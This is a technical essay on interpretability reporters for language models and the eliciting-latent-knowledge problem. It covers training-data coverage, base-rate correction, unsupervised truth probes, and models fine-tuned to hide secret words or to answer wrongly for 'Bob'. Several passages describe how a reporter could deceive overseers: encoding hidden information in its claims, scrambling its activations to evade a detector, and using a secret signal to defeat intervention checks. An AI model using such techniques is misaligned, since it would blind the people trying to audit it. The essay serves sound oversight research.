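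Edited rivals are also weak training data because a scorer can learn to spot the edits without checking the claims against the activation. In the line-up tests, a judge with the wrong transcript still scored 0.60, where chance is 0.50, and a scorer trained on thousands of such edits would get better at recognizing them. Pairs like Alice and Bob avoid this problem because each claim is true of one activation and false of the other, so the scorer can't judge it from the claim alone. Training can also penalize false claims directly, but when *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* added such a penalty late in training, the NLA became less sensitive to concepts injected into the subject model.

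Training with these objectives requires someone to know which account is false. That is feasible for claims about the text. For claims about the subject model's reasoning, the hint experiment suggests a way to get a few known examples. Researchers can run the model with and without the hint, then pair cases where the hint changed the answer with similar cases where it didn't. The claim that the hint caused the answer is then true of one activation in each pair and false of the other. Researchers can't build such pairs for a motive they don't know how to switch on and off.

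## What the training data must cover

Experiments like the one with hints can supply some pairs with known answers, but a builder will want to use the reporter on other activations and claims. Whether this works depends on coverage, which means that training includes the kinds of activations, claims and contrasts that will come up in use. Coverage involves four assumptions, and the reporter fails in a different way depending on which one is false.

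### Activations in use resemble those in training

A training loss is an average over training examples, so a reporter's outputs in a region of activation space with no training activations don't affect it. Two reporters with the same loss can therefore give opposite answers there. *Local Support Learning* (2026) gives a one-dimensional example. One class of training examples lies between 0 and 1, and the other starts at 2. A classifier that accepts everything below a threshold makes no training errors if the threshold is anywhere between 1 and 2. All of these classifiers also accept everything from −10 to 0, where there were no training examples.

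More data of the same kind can't fill a complete gap, where the training data never reach a region. In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of ratio estimation in fields from chemistry to climate science, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) distinguish complete gaps from thin overlap, where the data reach a region but only rarely. They warn against treating a complete gap as thin overlap. For instance, capping extreme ratios makes the output more stable but can't supply the missing information.

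More samples can overcome thin overlap, but the number needed can be enormous. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that classifiers usually estimate density ratios well when two distributions are less than about 20 nats apart in KL divergence, and often badly beyond that. In its toy problem, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. Estimates can also fail below 20 nats. In *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021), a classifier gets the ratio clearly wrong for two normal distributions centred at (0, 0) and (3, 3), which are only 9 nats apart.

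It is hard to predict which changes in the data will matter. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested truth probes on medical questions. Changing the style of language or the medical specialty hurt the probes' performance less than moving to another collection of questions, even when both collections came from exams. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) performed poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

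### Every claim appears both true and false

If claim c is true of every training activation, p(c | h) and p(c) are both 1, so the ideal score log [p(c | h) / p(c)] is 0 for all of them. A reporter can match that score without learning how c shows up in activations.

Training can make a reporter worse at claims that its training questions don't cover. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* trained oracles on models that each hid one of five words, then tested them on models that hint at their word without saying it. A standard oracle named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same hidden word only 35%. A linear probe could still find the word in the oracle's late layers, so the information reached the oracle but didn't appear in its answer. The oracle probably learned to treat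 the hidden word as background, because it was a constant part of every activation and the training questions had nothing to do with it. The effect was much weaker for models that refused to discuss their word.

### Negatives differ in the fact of interest and in little else

A contrastive scorer learns a ratio relative to its negatives. If the mismatched claims for activation h come from a distribution q(c | h), the ideal score is

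s(h, c) = log [ p(c | h) / q(c | h) ]

Random shuffling makes q(c | h) equal to p(c), which gives the ratio derived earlier. Now suppose that a claim consists of a topic t and a fact f about that topic. The ratio splits into two terms:

log [ p(c | h) / p(c) ] = log [ p(t | h) / p(t) ] + log [ p(f | t, h) / p(f | t) ]

Suppose one text in 10,000 is about lending a book, and the activation fully reveals both the topic and who lent the book to whom. The topic term is log 10,000, or 9.2. If the two people were equally likely to be the lender, the fact term is log 2, or 0.69. A scorer that uses only the topic will still pick the right claim out of 1,000 about 95% of the time. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the same problem with images. A classifier can separate photographs from random noise almost perfectly without learning anything meaningful about photographs.

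Negatives on the same topic as the true claim remove the topic term, so only the fact separates them from it. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) trains on captions that differ in meaning but are hard to tell apart. Several earlier studies had found that such captions help image-text models with the relationships between words. The training data also need negatives from other topics, because a scorer trained without them gives arbitrary scores to claims about the wrong topic.

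### The base rate is known

In the earlier example, an activation raised the probability that an author is a teenager from 10% to 60%, a likelihood ratio of 13.5 for "teenager" over "not a teenager". The same ratio gives very different probabilities at other base rates.

| Share of authors who are teenagers | Odds before the activation | Odds after | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 13.5 : 1 | 93% |
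| 10% | 1 : 9 | 1.5 : 1 | 60% |
| 1% | 1 : 99 | 0.136 : 1 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1 : 999 | 0.0135 : 1 | 1.3% |

A reporter trained on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, as in the classification data for activation oracles, would learn to say 93%. If π is the base rate in training and π′ the base rate in use, the correction is

odds in use = odds in training × [ π′ / (1 − π′) ] / [ π / (1 − π) ]

Going from 10% to 1% gives 1.5 × (1/99) / (1/9) = 0.136, or a probability of 12%.

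This correction works only if the reporter's probabilities were right for the training data, we know π′, and only the base rate has changed. The last condition means that each activation pattern must be as common as before in teenagers' posts, and also in everybody else's. The pattern's frequency in everybody else's posts can change if the mix of ages among them changes. Suppose that a pattern appears in 27% of teenagers' posts, 11% of posts by people in their twenties and 1% of posts by older people. If people in their twenties write a tenth of the non-teenagers' posts, the pattern appears in 2% of non-teenagers' posts, which gives the ratio of 13.5. On a site for students, where they might write nine tenths, it appears in 10%, and the ratio drops to 2.7. The probability that a teenager wrote a post with this pattern then falls from 60% to 23%, although teenagers still write one post in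 ten.

The new base rate can in principle be estimated from unlabelled data. If the pattern appears in 2.25% of posts on a new site, solving 27π′ + 2(1 − π′) = 2.25 gives π′ = 1%. But if non-teenagers on that site show the pattern in 2.25% of their posts instead of 2%, the same observation is consistent with no teenagers at all. The base rate is hardest to estimate this way when the claim is rarely true, and an auditor looking for deception is usually trying to find out the base rate.

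Using a rate from another dataset is risky too. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had a judge decide whether each of 4.7 million NLA explanations concerned the threat an auditor was looking for. The share that did ranged across models from 1.3% to 30% on three datasets and from 68% to 86% on a fourth, where the prompts told the model to guard an access code.

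### The 2026 stress test of unsupervised elicitation

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for getting true answers out of a model on tasks that people can't label. The methods use prompts and linear probes, not reporters, but a reporter's training data can have the same defects as the data in these tests. Unsupervised methods receive only unlabelled examples of the hard task, while easy-to-hard methods receive labelled examples of an easier task.

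The subject models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The prompts either contained the question alone or added examples labelled with the model's own earlier answers. The probes included contrast-consistent search (CCS), the main direction of difference between "yes" and "no" activations (PCA), and a probe trained to judge which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would transfer. Prompts and probes that used the true labels showed what was achievable.

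The challenge that most resembles a bad choice of negatives is data in which another property stands out more than truth. The researchers took school maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and added a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead changed the punctuation of a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost less than 5 points, and when they changed its tense, most lost less than 2. On LIAR, a set of political statements from a fact-checking site, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but every method except the PCA ensembles gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness.

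An unbalanced training set is another challenge. CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct, but when every solution was incorrect they did at least as well as with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. Simple arithmetic may explain the first result but not the second. Suppose that the "yes" activations are u + τ for correct claims and u − τ for incorrect ones, where τ is the part that represents truth. If a share π of the claims is correct, the average is u + (2π − 1)τ. CCS subtracts this average, which leaves 2(1 − π)τ for correct claims and −2πτ for incorrect ones. If all the claims are correct, nothing remains for the probe to find, but the same is true if all the claims are incorrect, so the methods should have failed in both cases.

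A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. Methods were scored by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. No method that used training sets that were 99% or 100% safe scored above 0.75. The number-comparison probe, which doesn't use these sets, scored 0.87 on the 70B model but only 0.67 on the 8B model. In a shorter account of the work, Canavan and colleagues add that scores were low even with balanced training data, which they attribute to features such as answer length.

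The remaining challenge is questions without a definite answer. The researchers mixed the maths solutions with political value judgements, which should get scores in the middle. They measured

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores on maths and X an equal mixture of maths and political scores. The value is 50% if both kinds of question get the same distribution of scores, and it approaches 100% if the political scores all cluster around the maths average. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Prompting with the model's own labels ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

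The paper proposes two methods. The first trains a probe on the CCS loss and the labelled easy task together, using the unlabelled data to find which properties stand out and the labels to exclude the wrong ones. The second combines up to 256 random probes or PCA directions, weighted by their agreement with one another or by their success on the easy task. PCA ensembles avoided the political shortcut on LIAR but not a similar one in a set of offensive comments, and neither method worked reliably on all three challenges. The results may slightly overstate performance, because the researchers used the true labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". Nobody has such labels in a real application, so a failure could go unnoticed.

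A builder could also use a weak classifier to label the training set roughly, then resample it to a more even mix. Canavan and colleagues suggest this but point out that the rough labels could have the same problems with salient properties and unanswerable questions.

### From easy questions to hard ones

The jump from comparing numbers to detecting malware shows that transfer from an easy task is possible but can depend heavily on the model. Other results suggest that the variety of the training questions also matters a great deal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on different kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind, and probes for five of the truth types transferred well to one another. But a probe trained on "expectation-inverted lying" (the paper's term) scored about 0.28 on those five, well below chance.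 A probe trained on every kind did well on all of them, so the activations contained a usable signal that the narrow training sets had not isolated.

A probe trained on simple facts can fail even when the only change is the word "not". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both. A builder who tested only on simple facts would have had no reason to choose the middle layers.

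### From one layer or model to another

Some reporters can read layers they never trained on. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, an NLA trained only on layer 24 identified the secret words of several models more reliably from earlier layers than from layer 24. This is plausible because all layers share the residual stream and the word may be more prominent early on. The same paper gave NLAs averages of many neighbouring activations, to cover long transcripts with less compute. An NLA trained with such averages in a quarter of its examples was better at finding secret words and injected concepts in wide averages than one trained without them.

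The most detailed measurements of coverage come from moving linear tools between models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used unlabelled prompts to fit linear maps between the activations of 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. It then transferred tools between models, including a direction that makes a model refuse requests and one that scores answers for correctness. The table gives the transferred tool's effect as a share of the effect of the target model's own tool.

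| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC science questions | Correctness, TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts like those the tool reads | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| School maths only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but they lacked the candidate answers that the correctness direction reads, so the map had covered the subject without covering the relevant activations.

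Armstrong and colleagues also give a coverage score that needs no labels from the target model. For a direction δ,

coverage = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

where the rows of X are the training activations with their mean subtracted and λ is the penalty used in fitting the map. Along an axis on which the training activations have a total squared spread of v, S keeps the fraction v / (v + λ). If v is 19 times λ, it keeps 95%, and if the training activations never vary along that axis, it keeps nothing. Refusal directions with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. The score doesn't show which pairs of models correspond well, and a reporter is not a linear map, so these thresholds won't carry over directly. But the experiments do show how a few unlabelled examples of the right kind can matter more than thousands of others.

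### From the original model to a fine-tuned one

An auditor often has a reporter for the original model and wants to read a fine-tuned copy. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs for four models to 20 copies of each, with each copy fine-tuned to hide a different word. They measured the activation shift, the squared distance between the two models' activations divided by the original model's variance on neutral prompts. The shifts below are medians, and the changes in FVE are averages.

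| Subject model | Shift, prompts about the secret | Change in FVE | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.09 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

The NLAs mostly still worked after light fine-tuning, but they lost performance on the prompts that matter most to an auditor. The shift alone doesn't predict the loss, as the larger Gemma model shows. The original NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been heavily retrained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

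A good FVE doesn't guarantee true claims, so testing the content of the claims is more convincing. Torrielli and colleagues gave the same prompts to model copies that each hid the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and read the copies with the original models' NLAs. At positions where the text was identical, the NLAs named the copy's own word 12 to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because identical text would give the same result for every copy.

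Reporters can also describe the difference between the two models' activations, as the oracles did for models trained on bad advice, but standard NLA training doesn't include these difference vectors. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues added them, the Qwen NLA's explanations named hidden words absent from this training 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. The Gemma-3-12B NLA improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

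Evidence is mixed on whether methods that work on a base model also work on a chat model. Armstrong and colleagues mapped correctness directions between the two kinds of model and recovered 93 to 101% of the effect on TruthfulQA when the map's training data covered the task, but 61 to 92% on ARC. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes transfer between factual truth and sycophancy much better in base models than in chat models. A reporter that passes its tests on a base model therefore needs new tests after chat training.

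### Checks before using a reporter on new data

- **Hold out whole domains.** Armstrong and colleagues' maps had an average R² of 0.47 when they were fitted on all nine domains of questions, but −0.62 on a domain left out of the fitting. (R² has the same scale as FVE.) Holding out random examples from all nine would have hidden the problem.
- **Compare the activations.** The activation shift works for a fine-tuned copy. For other changes, a builder can train a classifier to tell training activations from new ones. If it succeeds easily, the builder should find out what it is detecting before trusting the reporter.
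- **Count true and false examples.** Every kind of claim that matters should have plenty of both, with similar wording and on the same topics.
- **Plot the log-ratios.** *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) suggests comparing histograms of the estimated log-ratio for the two groups. For a reporter, these could be cases where a claim is true and cases where it is false. If the histograms don't overlap, the reporter may still rank cases correctly, but the size of the ratio is unreliable.
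- **Keep the words and change the context.** Bauer and colleagues give the oracle activations from identical tokens that follow different earlier text. If the context changes what the model represents, the oracle's answers should change too.
- **Label a sample of the new data.** Chen and colleagues note that a classifier's score can serve as a ratio only after a separate check of its calibration. If a reporter gives 200 claims a probability of 12%, about 24 of them should be true, give or take 9. If about 24 are true but the reporter gave them 60%, it may still be using the base rate from its training data.

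## Does the reporter say what the model knows or what a person would believe?

Checking a reporter's calibration requires labels, which usually come from people. When people misjudge a question, a reporter that makes the same mistake will look well calibrated. The human simulator can therefore pass these checks at least as easily as the direct translator. Only the direct translator reports what the subject model represents as true, so it matters which of the two the training objectives tend to produce.

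### When people are right 98% of the time

Suppose that people label 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 980 right, and that the subject model represents the correct answer to all 1,000.

| Questions | Scored against | Human simulator | Direct translator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | People's labels | 100% | 98% |
| The 980 that people got right | People's labels | 100% | 100% |
| The 20 that people got wrong | The truth | 0% | 100% |

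Training on all 1,000 labels favours the human simulator. The direct translator can limit its losses by giving its answers a probability of 98% instead of 100%, but its average loss per question is then still

−(0.98 · log 0.98 + 0.02 · log 0.02) = 0.098

while the human simulator's can be close to 0. Over 1,000 questions the gap is 98 nats, or 141 bits. If training worked like Bayesian updating, which is only a rough comparison, the direct translator would have to start out 2¹⁴¹ times as probable as the human simulator to win.

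The two reporters have the same loss on the 980 correct labels, so even a slight preference for one would decide the outcome. That preference would have to come from something other than the labels, such as the reporter's starting weights or a penalty in the loss.

Researchers can't delete the 20 wrong labels, because finding them requires knowing the right answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest three ways to get close to clean data. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. A critic model could point out how people might have been fooled, so that researchers can drop the doubtful questions. Researchers could also look for the few examples that push the reporter most towards human simulation, and relabel them more carefully. Christiano and colleagues are fairly hopeful about these methods, and consider the tie on clean data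 the more fundamental obstacle.

### Why a likelihood ratio does not break the tie

Contrastive training scores a label y by its ratio to the base rate, log [p(y | h) / p(y)]. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the human simulator's average score on the 1,000 questions is log 2, or 0.693. The direct translator's is

0.98 · log (0.98 / 0.5) + 0.02 · log (0.02 / 0.5) = 0.595

The gap is 0.098 again. The base rate p(y) depends only on the data, so it's the same for both reporters and cancels when we compare them. On the 980 clean questions, both reporters score 0.693 if the answers are still evenly split.

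Comparing a claim with its negation doesn't help either. To estimate p(h | c) and p(h | not c), a scorer needs examples that people labeled true and examples they labeled false. If all the labels are correct, "c is true" and "a person would believe c" hold for the same examples, so they have the same likelihood ratio for every activation in the training set.

There is little reason to expect activations to reveal less about people's beliefs than about the facts, a difference that would break the tie in favor of the reporter that says what the model knows. People label a case by reading the text, and a reporter can often recover much of that text from the activations. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous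 people. If the model does represent them, a reporter could read such a belief directly from the activations without working out what a reader would conclude.

Harder negatives help only if the two reporters disagree about them. Two vault scenes that differ only in whether a thief steals the diamond in full view make a good hard pair, but both reporters can tell them apart. If the thief also hacks the camera, only the direct translator can tell the scenes apart, and somebody who knows about the theft has to provide the label.

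Reconstruction uses no labels after the warm start, so it avoids this particular tie. For example, two computer programs may look equally sound to a person even though the subject model has detected a flaw in one of them. A human simulator would call both sound. A description that mentions the flaw can earn a higher reward because it helps the reconstructor tell apart the subject model's activations for the two programs.

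In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ELK proposals and gave them to 32 of the 197 it received. One group of proposals rewarded the reporter for answers that help another AI, most commonly a model that has to guess the predictor's activations, which is close to the design of an NLA. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that encodes other information in its answers. Researchers can remove the easy codes by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent, but many questions have several answers that a person would find plausible. If nothing in the video depends on what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can use its claims about the moon to transmit something else. The invented names in NLA descriptions could work in the same way, and a paraphrase would preserve them.

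### Cases where somebody knows the truth

Labels can break the tie if some of them come from someone who knows more than an ordinary observer. In the example above, 20 wrong labels count against the direct translator. It gets the better score if the researchers add more than 20 correctly labeled questions that people would get wrong.

Experimenters can create such questions by setting up the deception themselves, as Anthropic's testers did when they rigged the code tool. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tampers with the camera and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who considers only three others will miss the tampering, and so will a reporter that simulates this observer. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred would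 get every such scene right, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that people don't understand.

Another proposal in ARC's contest was to train the reporter on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, H(1) to H(N), hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. ARC objects that the reporter may learn to simulate some H(M) who is better than every evaluator in training but can still be fooled. Tagging each example with its evaluator's number would stop a single H(M) from fitting all the data, but the reporter would then have to answer for a number that never occurred in training, and we don't know how it would behave.

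Harris and colleagues tried a small version of this with a language model's ordinary output. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was correct, with a reward that partly favoured agreeing with the user. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, and none of the evaluators in training was strict. When the prompt described a strict evaluator, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, the model stayed sycophantic. The result is encouraging, but the model had probably learned to add single digits long before this training, and the experiment doesn't test cases where even the best evaluator would be wrong.

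### Constraints on how the reporter computes its answer

If the labels can't distinguish a reporter that translates the model's internal states from one that predicts what a person would believe, a penalty on the reporter's computation might. Christiano and colleagues consider several such penalties and, for each, describe a reporter that would get around it.

Penalising complexity seems promising only if the direct translator's definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms are shorter than the human simulator's model of how a person reasons. The definitions get longer as the predictor gets more detailed, while the model of the person stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. If the predictor tracks every cell and people think in terms of objects made of many cells, the direct translator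 has to store the full cell pattern of each object. For large enough objects, this takes more space than a description of how the objects behave.

A complexity penalty would be even weaker for the reporters in use today, because they start as copies of a language model, which already contains a detailed model of how people reason. If the penalty applied only to the changes made in fine-tuning, it would leave out most of the human simulator's complexity.

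Penalising computation time is more promising. The direct translator can look up conclusions that the predictor has already computed, whereas the human simulator has to work out a person's conclusions from scratch. This advantage disappears if the training questions are so easy that answering them with the person's own model of the world takes little computation. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly designed dataset would make direct translation reliably faster.

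A related penalty applies to reading the late stages of the predictor's computation, where the finished video is. The direct translator could stop reading once the predictor has computed where the diamond is. The penalty fails if a careful robber hacks the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor then computes what a person will believe before it computes whether the theft happens, so a reporter can stop reading earlier by reporting the belief.

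A consistency requirement compares the reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose that a harmless-looking action in the vault's plan helps to corrupt the camera. With this action, the predictor gives tampering a 49% probability and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% probability, so the diamond looks safe in about half the cases. A person who doesn't understand the action considers tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely. The human simulator therefore gives each a 50% probability whenever the diamond looks safe. Over many cases, it reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time, but both together only 0.5% of the time. Independent events with these frequencies would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering and a safe diamond as independent, so a penalty on strange correlations would favour it.

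A more elaborate human simulator could learn which correlations people check and adjust its answers to remove them. It would first need to find out where the person is wrong about the world, which might require running the predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues suspect that an approximation that needs less computation would often be enough, but they call this counterexample "very far from watertight".

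Some contestants proposed penalising the reporter during training whenever a second network could use the reporter's internal activations to predict human behaviour. ARC answers that a reporter could still simulate a human if it scrambled its activations so that the second network couldn't use them. Many researchers think a program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that nobody can do anything with it except run it, and ARC expects much simpler scrambling to defeat the concrete proposals.

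Abram Demski's prize-winning proposal uses the reporter to define interventions on the predictor. It works as follows:

1. Start from a scene in which the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe.
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer that the diamond is gone.
3. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on the changed part.
4. Ask the reporter further questions, and have a person judge whether the answers fit a theft.

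A reporter can defeat this by treating one small part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If the signal has changed, the reporter decodes the change into a description of the requested scenario and simulates a person who has been told about that scenario. Changing the signal takes a smaller edit than representing a theft, so the search in step 2 will select the signal change.

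This trick works because the reporter supplies the answers that people check. In the carrot couplet experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked what the subject model wrote after the edit, which the reporter doesn't control. This behavioural check is harder to fake, but it can only test claims about things that affect the model's behaviour.

### Quirky models: does a probe follow the truth or the output?

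The counterexamples describe reporters that training could find, and Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested what simple probes find in practice. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. Each of the 96 fine-tuned models answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic error when it contains "Bob". For addition problems, the Bob answer is "true" if the stated sum equals the correct sum with its first digit raised by one. For reviews, it is "positive" if the text contains any of 2,000 positive words.

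The researchers trained probes only on Alice prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn to predict either one. The same ambiguity arose earlier between the correct answer and a person's belief. Testing the probe on Bob prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output can differ, shows which one it learned.

The main score is the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

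share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three values are AUROCs measured against the truth. The floor comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling when trained on Alice prompts and tested on Bob prompts. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so it recovered 75% of the gap. This probe was a logistic regression on pairs of activations, one for each possible answer.

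Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on its training distribution as at the best layer. This method worked in this case, and it resembles the penalty on reading late stages of the computation.

With Mistral 7B, the average share recovered also fell from 63% to 41% when the prompts came in many styles, and rose back to 61% when every prompt ended with the same question about factual correctness.

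Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that can flag when a model is answering in an unusual way, even when nobody knows the right answer. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on easy Alice prompts, fitted a normal distribution to them, and measured how far a new case lay from its centre. For the best probes, this distance separated hard Bob prompts from hard Alice prompts with an AUROC of 0.95.

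These results are good evidence that a model can represent the truth while it outputs something else, and that a probe can find the truth without seeing any examples of the error. They are weaker evidence about reporters, because a linear probe is so simple that it can only pick up what the activation already contains in a simple form. A reporter with billions of parameters can recover the question from the activation and work out how a person would answer it.

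### Consistency is not specific to truth

Burns and colleagues based CCS on the idea, set out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), that few features other than truth are consistent across a statement and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a huge number are. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let g be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs p₊ = g for the "yes" version and p₋ = 1 − g for the "no" version has a CCS loss of

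[ g − (1 − (1 − g)) ]² + min(g, 1 − g)² = 0

which is the lowest possible. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can compute such a property or that training would find it, so the researchers also ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

The researchers started with film reviews and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, which is chance. Methods based on clustering or on the main direction of variation learned to detect the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes. The researchers then replaced the added words with a character's randomly chosen opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. But they may not have represented an opinion at all, since a probe could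 get the same score by detecting whether "positive" or "negative" occurs twice.

Another experiment avoids this problem because the prompt never states Alice's opinion on the question. The task is to name the topic of a text. The examples in the prompt show Alice answering correctly except when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

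Farquhar and colleagues expect that more consistency requirements will not solve the problem, because a person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own. Their experiments with actual probes support ARC's worry, although in most of them they deliberately made the competing feature prominent.

CCS's seemingly better results on the quirky models came from probes trained on Alice's easy questions, where the truth had no rival answer. Those probes rarely followed the model's output and recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test. When Mallen and colleagues fitted CCS to all the prompts, including Bob's, the share fell to 15%. CCS did worst on this kind of data, even though its main attraction is that it can use such data without labels.

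### Knowledge and verbalisation in 2026

If a model stores what it knows separately from what it is going to say, the training labels could determine which one a reporter learns to read. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked for this separation using 313 maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants of them. Llama-3.1-8B calculated an answer to one variant that was to count the licence plates with two different letters, despite the added condition that the two letters must be the same.

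The researchers trained two linear probes on the activations while each model wrote its solution. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is really unsolvable. The verbalisation probe predicts whether the model treats it as unsolvable, according to a judge model. For the licence plates, the knowledge probe's output was "unsolvable" and the verbalisation probe's was "solvable".

They measured the similarity of the two probes' directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine ranged from 0.255 to 0.647 across seven models. They also added to the prompt a remark that the problem was very likely unsolvable, and counted how often this changed the verdict of only one of the two probes. The table shows the four models without special reasoning training.

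| Model | AUROC, knowledge | AUROC, verbalisation | Cosine | Only verbalisation changed | Only knowledge changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 | 35.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 | 29.5% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 | 27.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 | 55.2% | 8.4% |

Xiros and colleagues conclude that prompts change what a model says about solvability much more than what it knows. The evidence is suggestive, but the design favours this conclusion. They trained each probe on all the prompts together, and adding a remark doesn't change whether a problem is solvable, so training encouraged the knowledge probe to ignore the remark. The low cosines are also hard to interpret, because two noisy probes for the same feature would differ too. Consistent with this, Llama has both the weakest knowledge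 probe and the lowest cosine.

The "knowledge" label also records a fact about the problem that the model may not have detected. Pushing the activations along the two directions made Qwen models call unsolvable problems unsolvable more often, but had no detectable effect on what Gemma and Llama wrote. There is therefore little evidence that either direction affects whether Gemma or Llama calls a problem unsolvable.

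If the distinction holds up, it affects which labels a reporter should be trained on. Training it to predict the subject model's behaviour would favour the verbalisation direction, and the reporter would then miss knowledge that the model leaves out of its answers. Training it on the truth would favour the knowledge direction, but only if the examples include problems that the model represents internally as unsolvable and answers anyway. Without such examples, the two directions would fit the labels equally well.

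### Is a method that usually works good enough?

Christiano and colleagues defend their worst-case standard by arguing that a method that works on today's models may fail soon after models surpass people, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. They also find it faster to test ideas on simple imagined cases than to build and train each one.

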